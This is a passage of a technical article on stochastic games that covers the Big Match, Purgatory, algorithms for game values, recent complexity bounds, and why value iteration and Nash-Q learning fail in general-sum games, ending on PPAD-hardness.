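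To encode a sum of square roots, choose a whole number M whose square exceeds every aᵢ, and build one such game for each i with sᵢ = aᵢ/M². Then √sᵢ = √aᵢ/M. Add a chance state that leads to game i with probability proportional to 1 − sᵢ. These weights cancel the denominators, so the value of the chance state is a rational multiple of √a₁ + … + √aₙ plus a rational constant. Comparing this value with a suitable rational threshold therefore decides whether the sum is at least b. The value is easy to approximate, but comparing it with the threshold is hard when the two are extremely close.

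### The Big Match

Undiscounted payoffs create difficulties even when the value is as simple as 1/2. The standard example is the Big Match, which Dean Gillette introduced in 1957. At each step the column player picks 0 or 1, and the row player tries to predict the choice. A correct prediction earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Once the row player predicts 1, that step's reward repeats forever.

| | Column picks 1 | Column picks 0 |
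|---|---|---|
| Row predicts 1 | 1 forever | 0 forever |
| Row predicts 0 | 0, continue | 1, continue |

If the players know that n steps remain, the game is worth n/2 in total, or 1/2 per step. The row player achieves this by predicting 1 with probability 1/(n + 1), and the column player by tossing a fair coin. If this holds for n − 1 steps, the matrix game for n steps has rows (n, 0) and ((n − 1)/2, (n + 1)/2), and predicting 1 with probability 1/(n + 1) earns n/2 against either column. With a discount factor γ, the value is again 1/2 on the scale of a single reward, and the row player predicts 1 with probability (1 − γ)/(2 − γ) at every step.

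Both probabilities shrink to zero as the future becomes more important. In the limit the row player never predicts 1, so the column player can pick 1 forever and leave the row player with nothing.

If the payoff is instead the long-run average, the column player can still hold the row player to 1/2 by flipping a fair coin, but no stationary strategy guarantees the row player more than 0. If the row player predicts 1 with the same positive probability at every step, the column player can always pick 0, and the row player will eventually predict 1, be wrong, and get 0 forever. If the row player never predicts 1, the column player can always pick 1, and the row player gets 0 at every step.

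Letting the row player's probability of predicting 1 depend on the step number doesn't help. The column player can pick 0 until the chance of a later freeze is below ε, then pick 1 from then on. A freeze before the switch gives the row player 0, a freeze after it has probability below ε, and if the game never freezes, the row player's average payoff tends to 0.

The row player therefore has to react to what the column player does. In 1968 David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson proved that strategies of this kind can guarantee as close to 1/2 as desired. Renault gives a short version of the proof. The row player chooses a whole number M and keeps a score k, which starts at M, rises by 1 after each correct prediction and falls by 1 after each wrong one. At each step the row player predicts 1 with probability 1/(k + 1)². The row player thus takes little risk after a good run and more after a bad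 one, because a bad run means that the column player has often picked 1, the choice against which a prediction of 1 pays off.

To see why this works, we count the game as worth 1/2 while it continues and 1 or 0 once it has frozen. We claim that from a score of k, the expected worth at any later time is at least k/(2(k + 1)). Suppose this holds from the next step on.

- If the column player picks 1, the game freezes at 1 with probability 1/(k + 1)², and otherwise continues with score k − 1. The expected worth is at least 1/(k + 1)² + (1 − 1/(k + 1)²) · (k − 1)/(2k), which equals k/(2(k + 1)).
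- If the column player picks 0, the game freezes at 0 with the same probability, and otherwise continues with score k + 1. The expected worth is at least (1 − 1/(k + 1)²) · (k + 1)/(2(k + 2)), which is also k/(2(k + 1)).

The probability 1/(k + 1)² makes the two cases equal, so the column player gains nothing by choosing one over the other. The actual rewards before the freeze also average almost 1/2. At score 0 the row player always predicts 1, so wrong predictions of 0 never outnumber correct ones by more than M. Over T steps, the row player's expected average reward is at least M/(2(M + 1)) − M/(2T). For M = 49, this is at least 0.485 when T is at least 4,900.

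The score can take about as many values as there have been steps. In *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory*, Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman (2025) asked how much of this memory is necessary. If the opponent can see the row player's memory, no fixed number of memory states guarantees the row player a positive average in the Big Match. But in every zero-sum stochastic game, a number of states proportional to log n is enough for the first n steps, with probability close to 1, if the player updates the memory at random. In the Big Match, a deterministic update rule that ignores the clock needs a number proportional to n. Earlier work had shown that a fixed number is enough in the Big Match if the player has a clock and can hide the memory.

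### The Mertens–Neyman theorem

In 1981, Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman settled an open question by proving that every undiscounted zero-sum stochastic game with finitely many states and actions has a value. This means that for each starting state there is a number v such that, for every ε > 0, the row player has a strategy whose expected average reward over the first n steps is at least v − ε for all sufficiently large n, whatever the column player does. Likewise, the column player has a strategy that keeps this average to at most v + ε. Neither player needs to know how long the game will last, and the same strategies are within ε of optimal for the long-run average.

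The discounted values, put on the scale of a single reward, also converge to v as γ approaches 1. Truman Bewley and Elon Kohlberg proved in 1976 that this limit exists and equals the limit of the n-step values.

In the proof as Renault presents it, the row player acts at each step as if the game were discounted, and changes the imaginary discount factor as play goes on. High rewards move it towards 1, which makes the player more patient. Low rewards reduce it, so the player gives more weight to immediate rewards. These changes do little harm only if the discounted values don't vary too much as γ approaches 1. Bewley and Kohlberg guarantee this by showing that near γ = 1 each value is a power series in some root of 1 − γ.

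Given the theorem, one can try to compute undiscounted values by solving the discounted game with γ very close to 1. In Renault's earlier example, the value is 1/(1 + √(1 − γ)), which is within 0.001 of its limit only when 1 − γ is at most about one in a million. Other games require γ to be much closer to 1.

### Purgatory

A concurrent reachability game is a simple stochastic game in which the players move at the same time. Hugh Everett proved in 1957 that stationary strategies, which use no memory, come arbitrarily close to optimal in these games. The difficulty comes from the probabilities these strategies assign to moves.

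*Winning concurrent reachability games requires doubly-exponential patience* (Hansen, Koucký and Miltersen) presents the difficulty as a riddle. Dante must climb the seven terraces of Purgatory to reach Paradise. Each day Lucifer hides a penny heads up or tails up, and Dante guesses which. If Dante is right, he moves up one terrace. If he wrongly guesses heads, he returns to the first terrace. If he wrongly guesses tails, he is lost forever.

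With one terrace, Dante can guess tails with a small probability ε each day. If Lucifer hides heads, Dante wins that day with probability 1 − ε. If Lucifer always hides tails, Dante eventually wins, after 1/ε days on average. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the value is 1, but no strategy attains it. If Dante never guesses tails, Lucifer can keep him there forever by hiding tails, and if Dante does guess tails, he risks losing.

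Adding terraces multiplies the waiting time. With two terraces, let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that Dante guesses tails on the first and second. If Lucifer hides tails on the second terrace, Dante returns to the first about 1/p₂ times. If Lucifer also hides heads on the first, each of these visits carries a risk of p₁, so the total risk is about p₁/p₂. To keep this near ε, Dante needs p₁ to be about εp₂. Since p₂ must itself be about ε, p₁ must be about ε². With three terraces p₁ must be about ε⁴, and with seven it must be about ε⁶⁴.

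Hansen, Koucký and Miltersen proved that Dante cannot do much better. To reach Paradise with probability 3/4, he must at some point play an action with a probability of at most 12⁻³², or about 3 × 10⁻³⁵. Lucifer can then make the expected stay at least 2 × 10²⁵ years. Unlike in the Big Match, adapting to the opponent's behaviour does not help much. If Dante tosses a fair coin each day, he reaches Paradise within a week with probability 1/128.

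With n terraces, the required probabilities are doubly exponentially small, of the form 2 to the power −2^(cn) for some constant c. Writing such a number in ordinary binary notation takes exponentially many digits, so an algorithm that writes out a near-optimal strategy this way needs exponential space.

In Purgatory, Lucifer has a deterministic optimal strategy. But Chatterjee, Hansen and Ibsen-Jensen (2017) proved in *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Safety Games* that in other games the player who defends the target can also need doubly exponentially small probabilities. In *Some Complexity Results for Subclasses of Stochastic Games*, Chatterjee (2015) sketches the example, which joins a slightly simplified Purgatory to its mirror image, where the players exchange roles. The defender has a deterministic optimal strategy in each half alone, but not in the combined game.

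### How long iteration takes

*The complexity of solving reachability games using value and strategy iteration* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen, 2010) studies both classical methods on Purgatory. T rounds of value iteration compute the value of a version of the game in which Dante loses unless he reaches Paradise within T days. With one terrace, the estimates are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, so value iteration takes 99 rounds to reach 0.99. Strategy iteration on Dante's strategy produces the same numbers in the one-terrace game.

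With seven terraces, Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen ran strategy iteration for a hundred million rounds. The correct answer is 1.

| Rounds | Estimated value of the first terrace |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 0.069 |
| 10,000 | 0.134 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.194 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.248 |

They stopped there because standard computer arithmetic could no longer represent the strategies precisely enough. After t rounds of strategy iteration on this game, every probability in Dante's strategy is still at least 1/(2et), where e ≈ 2.718. A strategy that wins with probability 3/4 must include a probability as small as 12⁻³², so the method would take more than 6 × 10³³ rounds to find it.

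In a more general version, Lucifer hides a number from 1 to m. Dante advances if he guesses it, returns to the start if his guess is too low, and loses if it is too high. With N terraces, both methods can need roughly 2^(m^(cN)) rounds, which is doubly exponential in N, before their estimates rise noticeably above zero. A matching upper bound shows that no concurrent reachability game requires more rounds than this, up to the constant c. Even one terrace is hard when m is large. With m = 10, value iteration needs more than 36 million rounds to bring the error below 0.1.

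These counts reflect the methods used more than the difficulty of the problem. Luca de Alfaro, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman had already found a polynomial-time algorithm that decides which states of a concurrent reachability game have value exactly 1, and it quickly gives the right answer on Purgatory for any number of terraces.

### Exact algorithms

Earlier algorithms for general stochastic games either used iteration or translated the game into a logical formula about real numbers and passed it to a general decision procedure. Both could take exponential time even with a fixed number of states. In 2011, Hansen, Koucký and colleagues gave the first algorithms that run in polynomial time when the number of states is fixed, for discounted, reachability and average payoffs.

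One algorithm for discounted games finds the value of each state by bisection. To test a guess w for a state's value, it replaces that state with a fixed payoff of w and solves the remaining game, which has one fewer state, in the same way. It then computes the value of the matrix game at the replaced state. If the result is above w, the guess was too low. The values are roots of polynomials of limited size, so two different candidates cannot be arbitrarily close, and a precise enough estimate identifies the exact value.

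The required precision grows very fast with the number of states N. For discounted games, the running time is a polynomial whose exponent is O(N)^(N²). With ten states, the exponent is 10¹⁰⁰ even if the hidden constant is 1. The result shows that a large number of actions is not in itself an obstacle, but the bound is useful only when there are very few states.

Attia and Oliu-Barton (2018), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, found a more direct way to characterize the value of a discounted game. When the row player uses a deterministic stationary strategy i and the column player uses a deterministic stationary strategy j, the payoff solves a system of linear equations. It is therefore a quotient of two determinants, A(i, j)/B(i, j), with B(i, j) positive. For any number z, the values A(i, j) − zB(i, j) are the entries of a large matrix game. The value of the discounted game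 is the unique z for which this matrix game has value 0.

In the example game, where only Top/Left continues and γ = 1/2, the quotients are 1/(1/2) for Top/Left, 0/1 for Top/Right and Bottom/Left, and 1/1 for Bottom/Right. The matrix is:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 − z/2 | −z |
| Bottom | −z | 1 − z |

Both players randomise in this matrix game, so its value is 0 when (1 − z/2)(1 − z) = z². This simplifies to z² + 3z − 2 = 0, the equation found earlier. Using the payoffs (2, 0, 0 and 1) as entries would wrongly give 2/3, because that matrix describes players who randomise once and then repeat the same action forever. In the real game, they can randomise again at every visit.

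The formula works because, when the players randomise independently in each state, the determinant in the payoff's numerator is the average of the A(i, j) and the determinant in its denominator is the average of the B(i, j). So the payoff is at least z exactly when the average of A(i, j) − zB(i, j) is at least 0. When z is the true value, the row player's optimal stationary strategy guarantees at least 0 in the large matrix game, and the column player's optimal stationary strategy keeps the payoff in that game to at most 0.

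*New algorithms for solving stochastic games* (Oliu-Barton, 2018) turned the formula into algorithms that output exact values. Since the value of the matrix game falls as z rises, bisection on the single number z replaces the nested bisections of the older method. The running time is polynomial in the number of deterministic stationary strategies, so it is exponential in the number of states rather than doubly exponential. With two actions per state, each player has 1,024 such strategies for ten states and about a million for twenty. For average payoffs, Oliu-Barton proved how close to 1 the discount factor must be. With n states and p actions in each, writing down a sufficient γ takes on the order of pⁿ digits, and in Purgatory-like games p^(n/2) digits can be too few.

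### The bounds of November 2026

The need for exponentially many digits was also an obstacle to showing that approximate values have short proofs. In 2004 Krishnendu Chatterjee, Rupak Majumdar and Marcin Jurdziński claimed that, for any fixed error, approximating the value of a concurrent reachability game is in NP ∩ coNP, with a near-optimal strategy as the short proof. Etessami and Yannakakis found a serious error in the argument, which treated a quantity that grows like 1/(1 − γ) as constant. It later turned out that near-optimal strategies in the game Purgatory could need exponentially many digits, which makes them too long to serve as short proofs.

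In 2013 Søren Frederiksen and Peter Bro Miltersen shortened the description of a strategy by writing its probabilities in floating-point form, each as a short number times a power of two. But checking such a strategy still required an oracle, an imaginary device that answers any NP question in one step. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Asadi and Chatterjee, 2026) removes the need for the oracle, for average payoffs as well as reachability.

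An algorithm can write each number as a short sum of signed powers of two. The number 2⁻¹ − 2^(−2ⁿ) has about 2ⁿ binary digits, but in this notation it has two terms, whose exponents take about n digits. A computer can add, multiply and compare such numbers exactly in polynomial time. This notation also covers the discount factors γ needed to approximate an average payoff, which can be doubly exponentially close to 1. The quasipolynomial algorithm for discounted games does not help with such discount factors, because its running time depends on log(1/(1 − γ)), which is exponential for them.

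Each proof consists of a strategy for each player, with lists of lower and upper bounds on what each strategy achieves. When one player's strategy is fixed, the other faces an MDP. The Bellman map is monotone, so one round of value iteration is enough to test the bounds. They pass if the round doesn't lower any lower bound or raise any upper bound.

The hard part was showing that suitable lists are always short. Rounding the true values down can produce a list that fails the test, because different values may be doubly exponentially close. Asadi and Chatterjee instead apply a convex function, which bends upwards, chosen to lower each value slightly and make every entry short. A convex function of an average is at most the average of the function's values, so the new list still passes the test.

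Asadi and Chatterjee proved that comparing a game's value exactly with a threshold is PosSLP-hard, a stronger result than square-root-sum hardness. PosSLP is the problem of deciding whether a short program of additions, subtractions and multiplications, starting from 0 and 1, computes a positive integer. The integer can have exponentially many digits, since each squaring roughly doubles its length. To prove hardness, they built small games that negate, average and multiply values, and used them to simulate such programs. The comparison remains PosSLP-hard even if every move is deterministic, both players have only two actions, and the threshold is 1/2.

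The table uses two more complexity classes. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The class ∃ℝ, which lies between NP and PSPACE, contains the problems that reduce to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. A problem is in co-∃ℝ if swapping its "yes" and "no" answers gives a problem in ∃ℝ.

| Question about an average payoff | Earlier bounds | Asadi and Chatterjee |
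|---|---|---|
| Is the value clearly above or clearly below a threshold? | NP ∩ coNP with an NP oracle | NP ∩ coNP |
| Is the value at least a threshold? | in PSPACE, as hard as square-root-sum | in ∃ℝ ∩ co-∃ℝ, as hard as PosSLP |

Approximation is therefore now known to be in NP ∩ coNP but has no known polynomial-time algorithm, as was the case for turn-based games for decades. The only lower bound that Asadi and Chatterjee list is that approximation is at least as hard as solving simple stochastic games. If those games can be solved in polynomial time, as Kalai reported later that month, this bound is no longer evidence that approximation is hard.

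## Why does dynamic programming fail with mixed interests?

Shapley's argument requires that the one-step game in each state have a single value, and that small changes in the game's entries change that value only slightly. With mixed interests, both conditions can fail. Every finite discounted game still has a Nash equilibrium in stationary strategies, but value iteration may never reach one.

### Why a stationary equilibrium exists

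Fink's *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game* (1964) gave the example of firms that compete for a market and periodically revise their strategies. Masayuki Takahashi's *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games* (1964) also proved that an equilibrium exists. *FIXP-membership via Convex Optimization* (2021) outlines Takahashi's proof, which works with pairs (v, x). The first element, v, lists what each state is worth to each player, and x gives each player a stationary strategy.

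1. Given a pair (v, x), consider the one-step game in each state, where payoffs are the current rewards plus γ times the values in v. Find each player's best replies when the others play according to x.
2. Form a new pair from these best replies and the payoffs they earn. A player may have several best replies, so the map returns a set of pairs instead of a single one.
3. Look for a fixed point, a pair that belongs to its own set. There, each player's strategy is a best reply in every state, and v satisfies the Bellman equation of the MDP that the player faces when the others play x. No player can gain by deviating, so x is an equilibrium.

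Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a pair exists. The theorem requires the set of best replies to be convex, which holds because any mixture of best replies is also a best reply. It also requires limits of best replies to be best replies, which holds because payoffs vary continuously.

Each application of the map is easy to compute, since a small linear program finds a player's best reply in a state. But Kakutani's theorem does not imply that repeating the map leads to a fixed point. In matching pennies, the row player wins if two coins match and the column player wins if they differ. Starting from heads/heads, simultaneous best replies lead to heads/tails, tails/tails, tails/heads and back to heads/heads. The only equilibrium is for both players to toss fair coins, and the iteration never gets closer to it. Repeating a contraction would converge, but the map in the proof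 is not a contraction in general. Finding a stationary equilibrium is PPAD-hard, so the difficulty is not specific to this proof.

### One state, several values

Value iteration keeps only v and works out the strategies afresh in every round. This requires knowing what the next state is worth, which depends on the equilibrium that the players will choose there. Consider a state in which two players choose as follows, with γ = 1/2:

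| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 1, end | 0, 0, end |
| Bottom | 0, 0, end | 0, 0, go to state t |

Suppose that state t is worth 2 to the row player and 6 to the column player. After discounting, Bottom/Right is worth (1, 3). Both players want to coordinate, but the row player prefers Top/Left and the column player prefers Bottom/Right. Both outcomes are equilibria. In a third equilibrium, the row player chooses Top with probability 3/4, the column player chooses Left with probability 1/4, and each expects a payoff of only 3/4.

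So the state could be worth (3, 1), (1, 3) or (3/4, 3/4), and value iteration needs a rule for selecting one, such as choosing the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. If t is worth 6.02 to the column player, Bottom/Right totals 4.01 and Top/Left totals 4, so the rule returns (1, 3.01). If t is worth 5.98, Bottom/Right totals 3.99, so the rule returns (3, 1). A change of 0.04 in one estimate therefore changes the row player's value by 2. Under a contraction with factor 1/2, that value could change by at most 0.02.

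The possible values also have gaps between them. The average of (3, 1) and (1, 3) is (2, 2), but no equilibrium in which the players choose their strategies independently produces (2, 2). Kakutani's theorem therefore doesn't apply to a map that keeps only the values, which is why Takahashi's proof includes the strategies. *Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* (2013) describes the same obstacle in games with more general state spaces. Filling the gaps with averages restores the fixed-point argument, but it then yields a correlated equilibrium, in which the players' choices may depend on a shared random signal.

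### Nash-Q

Much of the work on selection rules comes from machine learning, which usually uses the action value, or Q-value. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total that player i expects if the players take joint action a in state s and follow their strategies afterwards. Q-learning estimates these values from observed moves and rewards and does not require the transition probabilities.

Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, extended this method to several players. After each move, the learner treats the Q-values in the next state s′ as a payoff table, finds a Nash equilibrium of it, and updates every player's estimate:

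new Qᵢ(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Qᵢ(s, a) + α · [ rᵢ + γ · (player i's equilibrium payoff in s′) ],

where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. With one player, the equilibrium payoff is the maximum, so this is ordinary Q-learning.

Hu and Wellman had introduced the method in 1998 with a convergence proof that relied on the update being a contraction. Bowling (2000), in *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, found a counterexample and stated stronger assumptions under which the proof works. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the conditions as follows. The players must try every joint action in every state infinitely often, and one of two properties must hold in all the payoff tables that arise during learning:

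- Every table has a global optimum, a joint strategy that gives each player the highest payoff available to that player anywhere in the table.
- Every table has a saddle point, an equilibrium in which any player who deviates makes the others better off.

The learner must also use equilibria of the required kind consistently. With global optima, each player's value is the largest entry in that player's table, which cannot change by more than the entries do. Saddle points allow an argument close to Shapley's. Suppose two players have two payoff tables whose entries differ by at most d, and let x be a saddle point of the first table and y a saddle point of the second. In the first table, player 1 does not lose if player 2 switches from x to y. Moving to the second table then lowers player 1's payoff by at most d, and switching to y there does not lower it further, because y is an equilibrium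 of that table. Player 1's payoff at x in the first table is therefore at most d above the payoff at y in the second. The same argument with the tables swapped shows that the two payoffs differ by at most d.

The tables must all have the same property because a single table can have both a global optimum and a saddle point, with different payoffs. In one version of the stag hunt, two hunters get 2 each if both hunt a stag and 1 each if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 1.5. Hunting the stag together is a global optimum, and hunting hares together is a saddle point.

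Albrecht and colleagues think even a single table is unlikely to have either property. The coordination example has no global optimum because its players have different favourite outcomes, and it lacks the other property because in each of its three equilibria some deviation hurts the other player. The conditions also apply to every temporary table that arises during the computation, so a user cannot check them beforehand by inspecting the rewards.

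These conditions are sufficient for convergence but not necessary. Hu and Wellman tested Nash-Q on two games in which players move around a grid, and the Q-tables violated the conditions in both. Learning always converged in the first game, which has one set of equilibrium Q-values, but sometimes failed to converge in the second, which has three.

### Friend-or-Foe and Correlated-Q

*Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games* (Littman, 2001) avoids the selection problem simply, by using a quantity that is always unique. A player who treats the other as a friend uses the largest entry in the player's own table, as if the other will help reach it. A player who treats the other as a foe uses the minimax value, as if the game were zero-sum. If the entries change by at most d, both quantities also change by at most d, so the updates are contractions and always converge.

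However, the result need not be an equilibrium. In the coordination example, two "friends" each aim for their favourite outcome, so the row player chooses Top, the column player chooses Right, and both get 0. To protect themselves, two "foes" randomise. The row player chooses Top with probability 1/4, and the column player chooses Left with probability 3/4. Each gets the guaranteed 3/4, but the row player could get 9/4 by always choosing Top.

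Correlated-Q, by Amy Greenwald and Keith Hall, still requires an equilibrium but uses correlated equilibria. As in a coarse correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint action and tells each player their part, but here no player gains by disobeying even after hearing it. Linear programming finds correlated equilibria efficiently, and the program can include a rule for selecting among them. The utilitarian rule maximises the total payoff, the egalitarian rule the payoff of the worst-off player, the plutocratic rule that of the best-off player, and the dictatorial rule that of one named player.

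In *Correlated Q-Learning* (2005), Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich proved that some variants of Correlated-Q converge to stationary equilibria in zero-sum and common-interest games. They also found that Correlated-Q learned equilibria on a standard set of test games, but Albrecht and colleagues know of no conditions that guarantee convergence in general. Utilitarian selection is the rule whose choice jumped in the example above.

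No selection rule can remove every jump, because jumps can occur even when the equilibrium is unique. Suppose only player 1 acts, choosing between stopping, which gives payoffs (1, 0), and moving to a state with values (v, 6), where the discount factor is γ = 1/2. If v = 2.02, player 1 moves and player 2 gets 3. If v = 1.98, player 1 stops and player 2 gets 0. Each case has only one equilibrium, whether Nash or correlated, so player 2's payoff jumps under every selection rule. This cannot happen in a zero-sum game, because whenever one player is indifferent between two outcomes, the other is too.

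### A turn-based game that requires randomising

*Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, 2005) uses this effect to construct small games on which value iteration fails. One has two states and γ = 3/4. Player 1 chooses in state 1 and player 2 in state 2. Each can keep the game in the current state or send it to the other state.

| | Reward to player 1 | Reward to player 2 |
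|---|---|---|
| State 1, player 1 keeps | 1 | 0 |
| State 1, player 1 sends | 0 | 3 |
| State 2, player 2 keeps | 3 | 1 |
| State 2, player 2 sends | 0 | 0 |

No pair of deterministic stationary strategies is an equilibrium, because the best responses go round in a circle:

- If player 2 keeps, player 1 should send. Sending leads to a reward of 3 forever after, worth 9 in total, while keeping is worth 4.
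- If player 1 sends, player 2 should send too. The game then alternates between the states and pays player 2 a reward of 3 at every visit to state 1. From state 2 this is worth about 5.14, while keeping is worth 4.
- If player 2 sends, player 1 should keep, because two players who always send leave player 1 with nothing.
- If player 1 keeps, player 2 should keep, because sending the game to state 1 would leave player 2 with nothing.

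Zinkevich and colleagues call such games NoSDE (pronounced "nasty") games, for "no stationary deterministic equilibrium". The definition covers two-player turn-based games with two states, at most two actions per state, and no chance moves. They proved that every NoSDE game has exactly one stationary equilibrium. In the equilibrium of this game, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 sends with probability 5/12.

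Each player randomises to keep the other indifferent, not to hide a move, since each sees everything the other has done. If player 2 sent slightly less often, player 1 would always want to send, and the cycle of best responses would start again. Friend-or-Foe misses the equilibrium under both settings, because both players always send when they are treated as friends and always keep when they are treated as foes.

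### Two games with the same action values

In the equilibrium, the four choices have these Q-values:

| | Player 1's Q-value | Player 2's Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, player 1 keeps | 4 | 4 |
| State 1, player 1 sends | 4 | 6 |
| State 2, player 2 keeps | 7 | 4 |
| State 2, player 2 sends | 3 | 4 |

Each player's two actions are tied, as they must be when both players randomise, but the table doesn't show how often each player should send. In an MDP this would not matter, because any mixture of tied actions is optimal. It matters here because player 2's choice makes a difference of 4 to player 1.

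*Multiagent Value Iteration in Markov Games* (Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich, 2005) gives a family of games that share this table. One of them is the original game with 1 added to player 1's reward when player 1 sends and when player 2 keeps. Player 2's rewards have not changed, so player 1 must still send with probability 2/3 to keep player 2 indifferent. But player 1 now gets more for sending, so to keep player 1 indifferent, player 2 must send with probability 3/4 instead of 5/12. This lowers the value of state 2 to player 1 from 16/3 to 4. After discounting, the loss is exactly 1, which cancels the increase in each reward, so all eight Q-values stay the same.

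An algorithm that derives strategies from Q-values alone would give the same answer for both games, and that answer would be wrong for at least one. For example, if player 2 used probability 5/12 in the second game while player 1 sent with probability 2/3, player 1 could gain more than 0.5 by always sending. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that for every NoSDE game there is another game with the same Q-values but a different equilibrium.

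Storing the state values as well would resolve this case. Player 1's value in state 2 is an average of 7 and 3, weighted by player 2's probabilities, so if that value is 16/3, player 2 must send with probability 5/12. Zinkevich and colleagues mentioned this possibility but knew of no algorithm that used it. Such an algorithm would also have to find the correct values. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that value iteration, starting from estimates of 0, does not converge to the equilibrium values of this game under any equilibrium-selection rule.

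### Cyclic equilibria

Instead, value iteration starting from 0 in the original game soon repeats the same five pairs of choices. Player 1's estimated value for state 1 ends up moving between about 5.2 and 6.8, well above the equilibrium value of 4. No ties occur along the way, so the selection rule makes no difference.

Zinkevich and colleagues proposed treating the cycle itself as the solution. In a cyclic equilibrium, the players go through a fixed list of stationary strategies, one per step, and start again at the end. At no point in the cycle can a player gain by deviating. Value iteration works backwards from the future, so its choices have to be played in reverse order. For this game, the result is:

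| Step in the cycle | Player 1, if in state 1 | Player 2, if in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | send | send |
| 2 | send | keep |
| 3 | keep | keep |
| 4 | keep | keep |
| 5 | keep | send |

If play starts in state 1 at step 1, player 1 sends, and player 2 keeps for three steps and then sends the game back. Player 1 is willing to send because three rewards of 3 will follow. Player 2 is willing to send the game back at step 5 because player 1 will return it at once, which gives player 2 another 3. The totals are about 6.8 for player 1 and 6.2 for player 2, compared with 4 and 5.3 from the same state in the stationary equilibrium. Neither player has to remember or punish past behaviour, but both have to keep the same count of steps.

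Zinkevich and colleagues proved that value iteration with utilitarian selection finds a cyclic equilibrium after finitely many rounds in every NoSDE game, from any starting estimate. For general games, they could guarantee only an approximate cyclic equilibrium. The estimates stay within a bounded region, so two of them must eventually come close to each other. If estimates k rounds apart differ by at most ε, the k strategies between them form a cycle in which no player can gain more than εγ/(1 − γᵏ) by deviating. The argument does not establish how many rounds this takes or how long the cycle will be.

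Cycles can be very long when γ is close to 1. Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich (2006), in a talk also called *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, described a game in which two players take turns to quit or pass. The payoffs are (1, −2) if player A quits and (2, −1) if player B quits. A does best if B quits. B would rather nobody quit, but prefers quitting to having A quit. A will wait n steps for B to quit as long as 2γⁿ is above 1, which allows roughly 0.69/(1 − γ) steps. The cycle has 4 steps for γ = 2/3 and 8 for γ = 0.9, but about 693,000 for γ = 0.999999, so its length grows exponentially with the number of digits of γ.

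Zinkevich and colleagues also tested value iteration on random games with γ = 0.75, deterministic moves and whole-number rewards from 0 to 99. They ran it for 1,000 rounds and looked for cycles of up to 100 steps. In the turn-based tests, they generated 1,000 games for each combination of two to five states and two to ten actions. Value iteration usually converged to a stationary equilibrium. Of the games where it didn't converge to one, 48% had no deterministic stationary equilibrium, and the rest had one that value iteration didn't find. Counting cycles as solutions raised the success rate to 99.99%.

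Games with simultaneous moves were harder. In 26% of the games with ten states and three actions per player, no rule converged to a stationary equilibrium among the eight tested, which included Friend, Foe and five versions of correlated selection. Failures became more common with more states, because a cycle in any part of a game prevents convergence. Utilitarian selection still found a cyclic correlated equilibrium about 99% of the time. These were small games with a moderate discount factor, and the 2005 talk left open whether value iteration always ends in a cyclic equilibrium. A cyclic equilibrium is also a weaker result than a stationary one, since the players' strategies depend on time, as they do in backward induction over a finite horizon.

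## How hard is it to compute a stationary equilibrium?

Value iteration can miss a stationary equilibrium, and there is strong evidence that no algorithm can find one quickly in general. Finding even an approximate stationary equilibrium is PPAD-hard in games with two players who take turns and a discount factor of 1/2. Finding a stationary CCE is just as hard, although linear programming easily finds a CCE of a normal-form game.

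### The End-of-Line problem

A stationary equilibrium always exists, so classes of yes-or-no questions such as NP do not measure how hard it is to find one. PPAD is a class of search problems that are guaranteed a solution for the same reason, which Constantinos Daskalakis describes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 23* as a parity argument on a directed graph whose vertices are all the strings of n bits.

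Two circuits describe the graph. One computes a proposed successor S(x) for each n-bit string x, and the other a proposed predecessor P(x). An arrow leads from x to a different string y if S(x) = y and P(y) = x. Each string then has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the graph consists of separate paths, cycles and isolated strings. The string of n zeros has an arrow out but none in. The End-of-Line problem is to find any other string at which a path starts or ends.

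With three bits, for example, the arrows might form the path 000 → 101 → 011, a second path 110 → 001, and a cycle through 010 and 111, leaving 100 isolated. The solutions are 011, 110 and 001. A solution always exists because the path from 000 has to end, and a proposed solution is easy to check. But following the path can take about 2ⁿ steps, and there is no obvious way to use the circuits to reach the end faster.

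PPAD contains every search problem that reduces to End-of-Line in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for one PPAD-hard problem would therefore give one for every problem in PPAD, including finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player normal-form game. Decades of work on that problem have produced no such algorithm. More direct evidence came in 2021, when Ruta Jawale, Yael Tauman Kalai and colleagues showed that PPAD-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm if learning with errors, a lattice problem used in modern encryption, is hard enough.

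Further evidence comes from algorithms that can only evaluate a map, without reading its description. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) builds on a known lower bound for these algorithms. They need 2^(Ω(d)) evaluations to find even a rough fixed point of a map from a d-dimensional cube to itself that stretches distances by at most a constant factor, whether or not they randomise. For contractions, O(d log(1/ε)) evaluations are enough to find an ε-approximate fixed point.

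This evidence is weaker than a proof of NP-hardness, but such a proof is unlikely. If a problem whose solutions always exist and are easy to check were NP-hard, NP would equal coNP.

### Why approximate equilibria are in PPAD

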